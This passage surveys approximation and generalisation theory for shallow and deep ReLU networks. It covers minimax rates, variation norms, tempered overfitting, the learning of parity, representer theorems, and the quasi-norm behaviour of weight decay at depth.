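The bound of order 1/√N holds for any function in the class, but a good estimator can do better. Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, studied outputs y_i = f(x_i) + noise, where the noise is Gaussian and f has a bounded ReLU seminorm on the unit ball. Their estimator minimises the squared error among functions that satisfy the same bound on the seminorm. Training a wide enough network with a suitable weight decay gives such a function, provided that training reaches a global minimum. The mean squared error against f is then at most of order

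N^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)),

apart from logarithms. No other method has a better rate for the worst function in the class, so this is the minimax rate.

They also proved that the worst-case error of any linear method is at least of order N^(−3/(d+3)), whatever the kernel. A linear method is one whose predictions depend linearly on the outputs y_i, such as kernel ridge regression, smoothing splines or a network with frozen hidden neurons.

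| Inputs d | Exponent for networks | Exponent for linear methods | Data needed to halve the error, networks | Data needed to halve the error, linear methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 2.4 times as much | 2.5 times as much |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 3.4 times | 20 times |
| 30 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 3.8 times | 2,000 times |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 3.9 times | 20 billion times |

We can recover both exponents from the approximation rates. With K adjustable neurons, the squared approximation error is of order K^(−1−3/d), and noise in the fitted weights adds an error of order K/N. The two are equal at K = N^(d/(2d+3)), where K/N is the rate for networks. With K fixed functions, the squared approximation error is K^(−3/d), and the same calculation gives the rate for linear methods. For a million examples with 30 inputs, ignoring constants, a network does best with about 720 adjustable neurons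 and has a squared error of 0.0007, while a linear method does best with about 285,000 fixed functions and has a squared error of 0.28.

The proof that no method beats the rate for networks uses the number of balls of radius ε in L² needed to cover all functions of norm at most 1. *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU^k neural networks* (2023) shows that the logarithm of this number is of order ε^(−2d/(d+3)). With N noisy examples, we can tell functions at distance ε apart only if this logarithm is at most about Nε², and setting the two equal gives the minimax rate for ε². In 30 dimensions with ε = 0.1, the logarithm is about 66, ignoring constants. For functions whose slopes are at most 1 it is about 10³⁰, so limiting the norm gives a much smaller class than limiting the slopes.

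The advantage over linear methods disappears for such larger classes. For functions with α derivatives, where α is less than (d + 3)/2, the best possible rate is N^(−2α/(d+2α)), and shallow ReLU networks attain it. For functions with one derivative and 30 inputs, even the best method needs about 65,000 times as much data to halve the error.

*Shallow ReLUˢ Networks in Lᵖ-Type and Sobolev Spaces* extends the minimax result to powers of the ReLU and to a wider family of noise distributions. For (t)₊^s the exponent is (d + 2s + 1)/(2d + 2s + 1). With 30 inputs, this is 0.55 for the cubic ReLU, compared with 0.52 for the ordinary ReLU. The improvement is small because it comes from a smaller class of smoother functions.

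Parhi and Nowak illustrated the difference between networks and linear methods by fitting two functions of two inputs with a ReLU network and a thin-plate spline, the two-dimensional relative of the cubic smoothing spline. Both methods recovered a sum of three Gaussian bumps well, but only the network did well on a triangular wave along a random direction. They tuned the penalties by hand and compared the results by eye, so the experiments only illustrate the theorem. The theorem's constants also depend on d in a way the proof does not specify.

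### A few relevant directions

Many targets depend on only a few combinations of the inputs. Adding irrelevant inputs does not change the variation norm of such a target, just as it does not for a single ridge function. The Hilbert space F2 lacks this advantage.

Bach derived how the error falls for several kinds of target when the norm limit is chosen well. "Lipschitz" means the slopes are bounded. Each input lies in a bounded range, and the table omits logarithms.

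| Target | Order of the error bound |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz function of all d inputs | N^(−1/(d+3)) |
| Lipschitz function of s unknown directions | √d · N^(−1/(s+3)) |
| Sum of k Lipschitz ridge functions | k√d · N^(−1/4) |
| Network of k ReLU neurons | k√d · N^(−1/2) |

The rate in the second row also comes from balancing two errors. A function with norm δ can approximate a Lipschitz function of s variables to within about δ^(−2/(s+1)), and the Rademacher bound adds about δ/√N. At the best δ, both are about N^(−1/(s+3)). With 30 inputs, halving the bound takes 32 times as much data if the target depends on only two directions (s = 2), and 2³³ times as much, or about 8.6 billion, if it can depend on all 30. For F2, Bach obtained only the first row's rate for all of these targets except linear functions.

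When only a few of the original inputs matter, measuring the hidden weights by their l1 norm is better still. For a linear function of q of the d inputs, the error bound is of order √(q log d/N). With a million inputs, ten relevant ones and 10,000 examples, this is about 0.12, whereas the bound for weights of ordinary length 1 is about √(d/N) = 10. Nobody needs to know in advance which inputs matter. But these guarantees are for the best function under the norm limit, and Bach found no algorithm that provably reaches it in polynomial time.

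### Fitting the noise exactly

These guarantees assume that the penalty is strong enough to leave some training error. If a network fits noisy data exactly, its norm grows with the number of examples. For N evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1 whose outputs are pure noise with standard deviation 0.1, the slope of the exact fit changes at almost every data point, and the smallest norm is about 0.2N². With 100 examples, the norm is about 1,950 and the Rademacher bound on the gap is above 1,500, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

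Yet the predictions can be reasonable. Joining the points with straight lines gives a function of smallest norm when weight decay does not apply to the thresholds. Halfway between two data points, the line averages their noise, and over a whole interval its mean squared distance from the true function is two thirds of the noise variance. The squared error on new noisy examples is therefore 5/3 of the noise variance, for any number of examples. This overfitting is tempered, which means the error settles above the best possible level. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches that level, and catastrophic if it grows without limit.

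If weight decay includes the thresholds, the fit has fewer kinks, and the result changes. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023) analysed this fit for random inputs between 0 and 1 in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*. They proved that overfitting is tempered with high probability for the absolute error, but catastrophic for the squared error.

The cause is a pair of data points very close together. For example, joining the points (0, −1), (0.1, 1), (1.1, 1) and (1.2, −1) with straight lines gives a plateau at height 1. The penalty on the thresholds favours a single kink, so the fit extends the two steep outer lines until they meet at x = 0.6, at a height of 11. Both functions have a total change of slope of 40. If the points were evenly spaced, the single kink would reach a height of only 2.

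A spike's height is roughly the middle gap divided by the longer of the two gaps beside it. For random inputs, the chance that both neighbouring gaps are shorter than a fraction t of the typical gap is about t², and the spike's height is then about 1/t. Halving t makes such spikes about a quarter as common but quadruples their squared height. Each doubling of height therefore adds about equally to the mean squared error, which keeps growing as more data bring taller spikes. The absolute height only doubles each time, so the mean absolute error stays finite.

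With evenly spaced inputs, a spike can at most double the height of the joined-up lines, and Joshi and colleagues proved that overfitting is then tempered for the squared error too. They also found that with random inputs the average error over all training sets is infinite, even for the absolute error. This happens because in rare training sets the first two inputs almost coincide, and the steep line through them continues to the edge of the interval.

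The fit with spikes also has the smallest possible norm when the thresholds are free. So for the same data, one function can have tempered squared error and another with the same variation norm can have catastrophic squared error. In one dimension, fitting with the smallest norm is not enough for benign overfitting. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* describes a body of work in which it is enough, but according to Joshi and colleagues, most such analyses concern linear and kernel methods or linearly separable data, in dimensions that grow with the number of examples.

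### Exact data

Without noise, the target itself fits the data exactly, so the exact fit of smallest norm never has a larger norm than the target, however large N is. The result of Parhi and Nowak still applies as the noise variance goes to zero. For random inputs and large enough N, the mean squared error falls at least as fast as N^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)), up to logarithmic factors.

The weighted variation norm gives a much slower rate. Li and colleagues proved a bound of order h^(3/4), where h is the fill distance. For well-spread points, this amounts to a mean squared error of order N^(−3/(2d)). In 30 input dimensions the rate is N^(−0.05), compared with N^(−0.52) for the ordinary norm. K neurons approximate the two function classes equally well, but the weighted class also contains large neurons on small caps that contain no data points, so its functions can be much harder to learn from examples.

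Li and colleagues also show that training does not have to find the exact minimum, since any fit whose weighted norm is at most a fixed multiple of the target's achieves the same rate. They prove a partial converse as well. If the error falls fast enough as the data become denser, and the fits do not rely on too many nearly identical neurons, then the target has a finite weighted norm.

### Learning parity

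Even with exact data, choosing the function of smallest norm can require more examples than necessary. Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford (2022), in *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias*, studied the parity function. Each input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is their product. The label depends only on whether the number of −1s is even or odd, so a ridge function along the direction (1, …, 1) can fit all 2^d inputs. This function is a zigzag with slopes of ±√d, and its norm is 2(d − 1)√d, or 1,980 for d = 100. Every ridge function that fits the data has a norm of at least order d^(3/2).

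A function that varies in many directions can fit the data with a smaller norm than the zigzag. Let d be even and let w be any list of d signs. A narrow triangular ridge along w, with norm 4√d, can fit all inputs that agree with w in exactly half of the coordinates and be zero on all other inputs. Each input belongs to a fraction q ≈ √(2/(πd)) of these ridges. Averaging the ridges over all w and dividing by q therefore gives a function that fits every input, with norm at most 4√d/q ≈ 5d. For d = 100 this is about 500, a quarter of the zigzag's norm. Minimising the norm therefore does not necessarily give a function of few directions, even when one such function fits the data.

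Ardeshir and colleagues then asked how well the smallest-norm fit predicts parity from N random examples. They compared two quantities:

- With probability at least ½, some function fits the N examples with a norm of at most 4N√(ln d)/d, as long as N is below a constant times d².
- Any function whose root-mean-square error on all inputs is at most 1 − α has a norm of at least αd/8.

If N is much smaller than d²/√(log d), the first norm is too small for the function to resemble parity. The smallest-norm fit barely improves on predicting 0 everywhere, which has an error of 1. For d = 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the two inequalities give an error of at least 0.8, if the unspecified constant allows that many examples.

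On the order of d³ examples are enough if we limit the predictions to the range from −1 to 1. This agrees with the Rademacher bound, which is proportional to √(d³/N) because the inputs have length √d and the norm is at most about 5d. Ardeshir and colleagues leave open where between d² and d³ the true number lies.

A method designed for parities needs only about d examples. Suppose the label is the product of an unknown subset of the inputs. If we write 0 for 1 and 1 for −1, the product becomes a sum modulo 2, and each example gives one linear equation for the subset. Slightly more than d random examples are usually enough to determine it. The lower bound on the smallest norm also holds for products of a fixed fraction of the inputs, so the gap between d and d² is not limited to the full product.

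### Bounds for trained networks

We can bound the norm of a trained shallow network by summing |a_k|‖w_k‖ over its neurons. With 60,000 examples, inputs of length at most 1 and G = 1, this sum must be at most about 3 to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. A single triangular ridge of height 1 and width 2 already has norm 4, so even some very simple functions have norms too large for this guarantee. In classification, the relevant quantity is the norm divided by the margin, since scaling down a network's outputs can make its norm arbitrarily small without changing the predicted classes. The bound covers the worst function in the class on the worst distribution of inputs, so a network may still predict well when its bound is large.

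Shilton, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing Kernel Banach Space Models for Neural Networks*, extended Rademacher bounds to feedforward networks of any width and depth, as well as to transformers and residual networks, whose connections can skip layers. They write the network's output exactly as a pairing between a vector that depends on the weights and one that depends on the input, as in the paired Banach spaces of shallow networks. Their general bound does not depend on the width but grows exponentially with the depth. A second bound depends on neither, but it requires the weights and thresholds to stay below a certain size.

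Whether trained networks meet that condition depends on the training. In an earlier paper by the same group, *Novel Kernel Models and Exact Representor Theory for Neural Networks*, Shilton, Rana and colleagues (2024) use the size of the random starting weights as a guide. They expect the weights to stay close to their starting values if the network is wide, the regularisation is strong or training stops early.

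## Networks with several hidden layers

A deep network repeats the hidden step of a shallow one. With weight matrices W_1, …, W_L and lists of thresholds b_1, …, b_L (here added instead of subtracted), it computes

h_1 = σ(W_1x + b_1), h_2 = σ(W_2h_1 + b_2), …, f(x) = W_L h_(L−1) + b_L,

where σ acts on each entry separately. The network has L weight layers and L − 1 hidden layers, so a shallow network has L = 2. The shallow theory relies on the output being linear in the measure over the neurons. In a deep network only the last layer enters linearly.

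### Composing shallow networks

The most direct way to get a function space for deep networks is to compose shallow networks, whose function spaces are known. But a shallow network ends with a linear layer, so composing two of them puts a linear layer between their hidden layers. Parhi and Nowak built their 2022 theory of deep ReLU networks this way, with linear layers of fixed width and skip connections. Their representer theorem gives a solution in which each shallow block has at most N neurons per output.

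With fixed widths, the sum of two such functions may not belong to the set. Suppose the linear layer between two blocks has width one. The map from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 0) can be computed through a single number, and so can the map to (0, x₂). Their sum is the identity, which requires two numbers.

*Neural Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces and Representer Theorems for Deep Networks* (Bartolucci, De Vito and colleagues, 2024) removes the width limit. Each hidden layer is an infinite list z of numbers whose squares have a finite sum. The kernel of a layer is σ(z_n), so its second argument is a position n in the list. The norm of a layer is the sum of the lengths of its neurons' outgoing weight vectors, and the penalty on a network is the sum of its layers' norms.

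Placing two of these networks side by side and adding their outputs gives another such network, so the set of functions is closed under addition. The cost is still not a norm on functions. For example, (x)₊ has cost 1 + 1 = 2, so a norm would assign 8 to 4(x)₊, but its cost is only 2 + 2 = 4.

A representer theorem for networks with several hidden layers gives a solution in which each hidden layer has at most N times as many neurons as the next layer has outputs. The proof fixes the values that an optimal network's layers take at the N data points and works backwards from the output. At each layer, it replaces the weights with the sparsest ones that produce the same values without increasing the training objective.

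The proof that an optimal network exists wrongly assumes that the output is continuous under weak convergence of the layers. For example, if one layer writes the input x to position n and the next layer reads it from there, the network computes σ(x) for every n, yet both layers converge weakly to zero as n grows. The theorem still holds because the backward argument turns any network into one of bounded width without increasing the objective, and an optimal network exists among those of bounded width.

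### Chains of kernels

Heeringa and colleagues connect the hidden layers directly. A neuron in the second hidden layer computes σ(g(x) + b), where g is a function from the shallow space. The kernel is therefore

κ(x, (g, b)) = σ(g(x) + b) β(g, b),

where β is a scaling factor, as in the shallow theory. Its second argument is a whole function together with a threshold. Integrating this kernel against measures over pairs (g, b) gives a space with a true norm, the least total variation, and the construction can be repeated for each further layer. For the ReLU with β = 1/(‖g‖ + |b|), the result is a space that Weinan E and Stephan Wojtowytsch introduced in 2020. In that space the path norm bounds the norm of a network. The path norm multiplies the absolute weights along each path from input to output and adds up the products.

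Applying the shallow representer theorem to each layer separately would make the widths grow exponentially with depth, since each of N neurons needs its own function g, and each g needs N neurons. Heeringa and colleagues avoid this growth by sharing neurons. On N data points, a function is a list of N numbers, so each hidden layer needs at most N neurons to form a basis for all the functions it must represent.

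Their theorem also includes the claim that one fixed set of hidden weights attains the norm of every function on the data, which can't be true in general. With the step function and two data points on a line, a neuron can be active at the left point, the right point or both, so its outputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). Any two of these neurons can produce the third pair only with total weight 2, although that pair has norm 1. The width bound still holds if the neurons in the last hidden layer can depend on the function.

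The choice of β matters more than in a shallow network. Heeringa and colleagues note that β can be constant for many activations, in which case only the last layer's weights contribute to the norm. With a sigmoid, the inner function g then adds nothing to the norm. Since a shallow sigmoid network can take any values at N distinct points, a single neuron σ(g(x)) with norm 1 can come as close as we like to any pattern of zeros and ones at those points. A small norm therefore doesn't prevent the network from fitting random labels. To avoid this, one has to restrict the functions g or make β smaller when g is large.

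Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, build this charge into the neurons. They start with affine functions whose weights and thresholds are bounded. Each further layer takes the functions f in the previous unit ball and forms the neurons

σ(s·f(x))/s, for every s > 0.

The next unit ball is built from these neurons as in a shallow variation space. A neuron tanh(s·f(x)) can therefore add as much as s to the norm, which is about its steepness. This construction gives a true norm at every depth, and for the ReLU it equals the path norm. As s grows, the normalised GELU neuron approaches the ReLU. Nakhleh and Nowak prove that the leaky ReLU, GELU and Swish give the same functions as the ReLU, with norms that agree up to depth-dependent factors.

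Ongie and Parhi describe another construction, by Wang, Xu and Yan, that treats an entire network as one neuron. It fixes a depth and width and uses the network's output as the kernel, with all the network's weights as the second argument. The resulting space contains combinations of many such networks running in parallel. Its representer theorem has the bound ND, where D is the number of outputs, as for shallow networks with several outputs. This construction does not correspond to weight decay on a single network.

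### Weight decay on a linear network

Ongie and Parhi start instead from ordinary training. They define the cost of a network as

(1/L) Σ ‖W_ℓ‖²,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W and the thresholds are free. We write R_L(f) for the resulting representation cost. As in a shallow ReLU network, we can move positive factors between layers, and the average is smallest when all layers have equal length. So R_L(f)^(L/2) is the smallest possible product of the lengths ‖W_1‖, …, ‖W_L‖. It doubles when f doubles, as a norm does. We call it the rooted cost.

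The easiest case to compute is a deep linear network, in which σ(t) = t and the output is Mx with M = W_L⋯W_1. A known result about matrix factorisation gives

R_L = Σ s_i^(2/L),

where the s_i are the singular values of M, the factors by which M stretches space along perpendicular directions. The rooted cost is called the Schatten-2/L quasi-norm. For L = 2 it is the sum of the singular values, which is a norm.

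Take L = 3, and let P₁ be the projection that keeps x₁ and sets x₂ to zero, and P₂ the projection that keeps x₂ and sets x₁ to zero. P₁ is the product of three copies of itself, each with squared length 1, so R₃(P₁) = 1. The rooted cost is also 1, and the same holds for P₂. The sum P₁ + P₂ is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which is the product of three copies of itself, each with squared length 2, so R₃(P₁ + P₂) is at most 2.

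No other factorisation has a smaller average squared length. If the factors are 2 × 2 matrices, the absolute determinant of each is at most ‖W_ℓ‖²/2, and the determinants multiply to 1. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the average squared length is then at least 2. The same bound holds for wider factors. So the rooted cost of the identity is 2^(3/2) ≈ 2.83, which is more than 1 + 1, and the triangle inequality fails.

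Without the root, the cost satisfies the triangle inequality, with equality for P₁ and P₂ (2 = 1 + 1). But it doesn't scale like a norm, because doubling a function multiplies R₃ by 2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59 instead of 2. P₁ and P₂ both have cost 1, but their average has cost 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26, so the set of matrices with cost at most 1 is not convex.

The lack of convexity changes which matrices training favors. Suppose the only condition is that the diagonal entries of M add up to 2. With L = 2, the identity, 2P₁ and every weighted average of the two have the smallest possible cost, 2. With L = 3, 2P₁ and 2P₂ both have cost 1.59, but their average, the identity, still has cost 2. As L grows, s^(2/L) approaches 1 for every positive s, so the cost approaches the rank of M. A matrix with singular values 1 and 0.01 has cost 1.01 for L = 2, 1.05 for L = 3 and 1.91 for L = 100.

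### Weight decay on a deep ReLU network

Ongie and Parhi prove that ReLU networks behave similarly. Running two networks side by side and adding their outputs adds their costs, so R_L(f + g) ≤ R_L(f) + R_L(g). Multiplying every weight matrix by |α|^(1/L), and adjusting the thresholds, multiplies f by |α| and the cost by |α|^(2/L). Together, these rules imply

‖f + g‖ ≤ 2^(L/2−1) (‖f‖ + ‖g‖)

for the rooted cost ‖f‖ = R_L(f)^(L/2). A measure of size that satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a constant factor is a quasi-norm. The rooted cost is a quasi-seminorm because constant functions have cost zero. The factor is 1 for L = 2, about 1.41 for L = 3 and 16 for L = 10. Ongie and Parhi add the size of f at one fixed point to obtain a quasi-norm, and prove that the resulting space is complete, which makes it a quasi-Banach space.

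The factor alone doesn't rule out that the rooted cost satisfies the ordinary triangle inequality. Ongie and Parhi rule this out when L is greater than 2, there are at least two inputs and two outputs, and the domain contains a ball. In two dimensions, their counterexample averages the functions

((x₁ + 1)₊, 0) and (0, (x₂ + 1)₊).

Each has cost 1, because a chain of single neurons with weights of length 1 produces it. Near the origin both neurons are active, and the average is half the identity plus a constant. At any point where a ReLU network is differentiable, its Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives, is a product of the weight matrices with some rows set to zero. The determinant argument therefore still works. The two largest singular values of the Jacobian have a product of at most (R_L/2)^L. Here the product is ¼, so the average costs at least 2^(1−2/L), which is above 1 whenever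 L > 2. (Ongie and Parhi report that ChatGPT-5.6 Sol Pro supplied an initial proof, which they rewrote with help from Claude Fable 5.)

A representer theorem holds despite the non-convexity. Ongie and Parhi prove that, for any number of weight layers, data fitting with the penalty λR_L has a solution with at most N² neurons in each hidden layer. If every hidden layer has at least N² neurons, the best weights under weight decay give a best function in the whole space.

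They also work on one layer at a time, holding the previous layer's outputs at the data fixed. The penalty on the layer then becomes a sum of lengths of weight vectors. The number of neurons needed is at most the rank of the layer's outputs at the data times the rank of the next layer's inputs, and neither rank exceeds N. The same argument reduces the widths given by Bartolucci and colleagues to at most N².

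The table compares the published bounds for 100 data points, three hidden layers and one output, starting from the input side.

| Construction | Second argument of the kernel | Sufficient size |
|---|---|---|
| Parhi and Nowak | one neuron's weights and threshold, within a block | 100 neurons per output of each block |
| Bartolucci and colleagues | position in a list | 1,000,000, 10,000 and 100 neurons |
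| Heeringa and colleagues | function from the layer below, and a threshold | 100 neurons per layer |
| Wang, Xu and Yan | all weights of a network | 100 networks in parallel |
| Nakhleh and Nowak | function from the layer below, and a steepness s | finite width |
| Ongie and Parhi | no kernel | 10,000 neurons per layer |

These bounds hold for different penalties, so a smaller width does not mean a better theorem. Of the results in the table, only Ongie and Parhi's covers weight decay on an ordinary fully connected network.

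### What depth adds

Adding a layer never removes functions from the space of Ongie and Parhi, because a network can use t = (t)₊ − (−t)₊ to pass its output unchanged through another ReLU layer. A second hidden layer adds functions such as the pyramid (1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|)₊, which has infinite cost in a shallow network when d is at least 2. A network with two hidden layers can compute it with 2d neurons for (x_i)₊ and (−x_i)₊, followed by one neuron that subtracts their sum from 1. The matrices have lengths √(2d), √(2d) and 1, so the rooted cost is at most 2d, or 200 in 100 dimensions.

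Finite networks with two hidden layers can represent every continuous piecewise linear function of up to 11 inputs. Four hidden layers are enough for 100 inputs, but nobody has found a continuous piecewise linear function that needs more than two. Ongie and Parhi leave open whether the function spaces keep growing beyond two hidden layers, and whether they eventually contain every function with bounded slopes.

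Nakhleh and Nowak found that depth adds almost nothing for functions of one input. The unit balls for deep networks are larger than the one for shallow networks by at most a fixed factor, whatever the depth.

A function with a small norm cannot oscillate quickly in any direction. To see this for one input, let q(f) be the total change of slope of f on an interval, counting the slope as zero outside it. For a line with slope w, q is 2|w|. Applying the ReLU cannot increase q. If f falls below zero with slope −b and later rises above zero with slope a, its slope changes by at least a + b in between. The slope of (f)₊ changes by b when f reaches zero and by a when f leaves it, a total of a + b. Combinations with total weight at most 1 cannot raise the largest q either. So if the first layer's weights have length at most 1, a function of norm M has a total change of slope of at most 2M at any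 depth. With several inputs, the same limit holds along every straight line.

This appears to conflict with the well-known result that deep networks can represent highly oscillating functions efficiently. Composing ten copies of the tent function 1 − |2x − 1| on the interval from 0 to 1 gives a function with 512 teeth and slopes of ±1,024. A network with ten hidden layers of two neurons each can compute it, and after the layers are balanced, its squared weights sum to about 137. The function's slope changes by a total of 1,023 · 2,048, or about 2.1 million, so a shallow network's squared weights must sum to at least about 4.2 million.

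The deep network's small weights multiply from layer to layer, and the product of its matrix lengths is 4¹⁰, or about 1.05 million. This is the smallest possible value because, thresholds aside, the product is at least the path norm, and q for this function is 2²¹. The deep network's rooted cost is therefore lower than the shallow one's by a factor of only two. Nakhleh and Nowak conclude that such separations between deep and shallow networks rely on compounded rescaling, not on repeated use of the nonlinearity.

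The same rescaling makes R_L a weak guide to complexity at large depth. Ongie and Parhi cite a theorem of Jacot that, for continuous piecewise linear functions, R_L ends up between the largest rank of the Jacobian and the bottleneck rank as L grows. The bottleneck rank is the smallest number of intermediate variables needed to write the function as a composition of two such functions. With one output, both ranks are 1 for every non-constant function. The pyramid in the plane has R₃ of at most 2.52, and passing it through further single neurons shows that R₁₀ is at most 1.32 and R₁₀₀ at most 1.03. For the tent with 512 teeth, R₁₀₀ is at most 1.32. A penalty λR_L with fixed λ therefore differs less and less between simple and complicated functions as the network gets deeper.

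### Explaining deep networks by norms

Ongie and Parhi see their theorem as support for earlier observations that norms may not explain the inductive bias of deep networks. The theorem does mean that several tools of the shallow theory are no longer reliable. An average of two best solutions may not be a best solution, and lower bounds from a paired space no longer have to be exact. These bounds depend only on the convex hull of the unit ball. For linear networks of every depth, this hull is the set of matrices whose singular values sum to at most 1, so the bounds cannot reflect the preference for low rank.

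Generalisation bounds are less affected. Taking the convex hull of a class does not change its Rademacher complexity, for the same reason that the best single neuron determined the complexity of the shallow class. Nakhleh and Nowak bound the complexity of their unit balls, and in many cases these bounds grow only mildly with depth. They also show that, for ReLU networks, the balls contain suitably scaled classes defined by several other weight penalties. A true norm can therefore still bound the gap between training and test error, even if weight decay minimises a different quantity.

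Ongie and Parhi also leave open whether a true norm agrees with the rooted cost up to a constant factor. The constant would matter in practice, because for linear maps of rank up to 100 and L = 10, the rooted cost can be anywhere from 1 to 10⁸ times the sum of the singular values. The theorem also does not settle whether the rooted cost is a norm for networks with one output.

The result relies on the ReLU's scaling and on full weight matrices, so it does not cover sigmoids, GELU, convolutional networks or transformers. The architecture can change the geometry even for linear networks. Weight decay favours functions with few frequencies in convolutional linear networks and gives sparse weights in diagonal ones. Bartolucci and colleagues leave convolutional networks to future work. Heeringa and colleagues can represent convolutional layers with their kernel chains by restricting the functions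 g, but they leave attention, the core operation of transformers, to future work.
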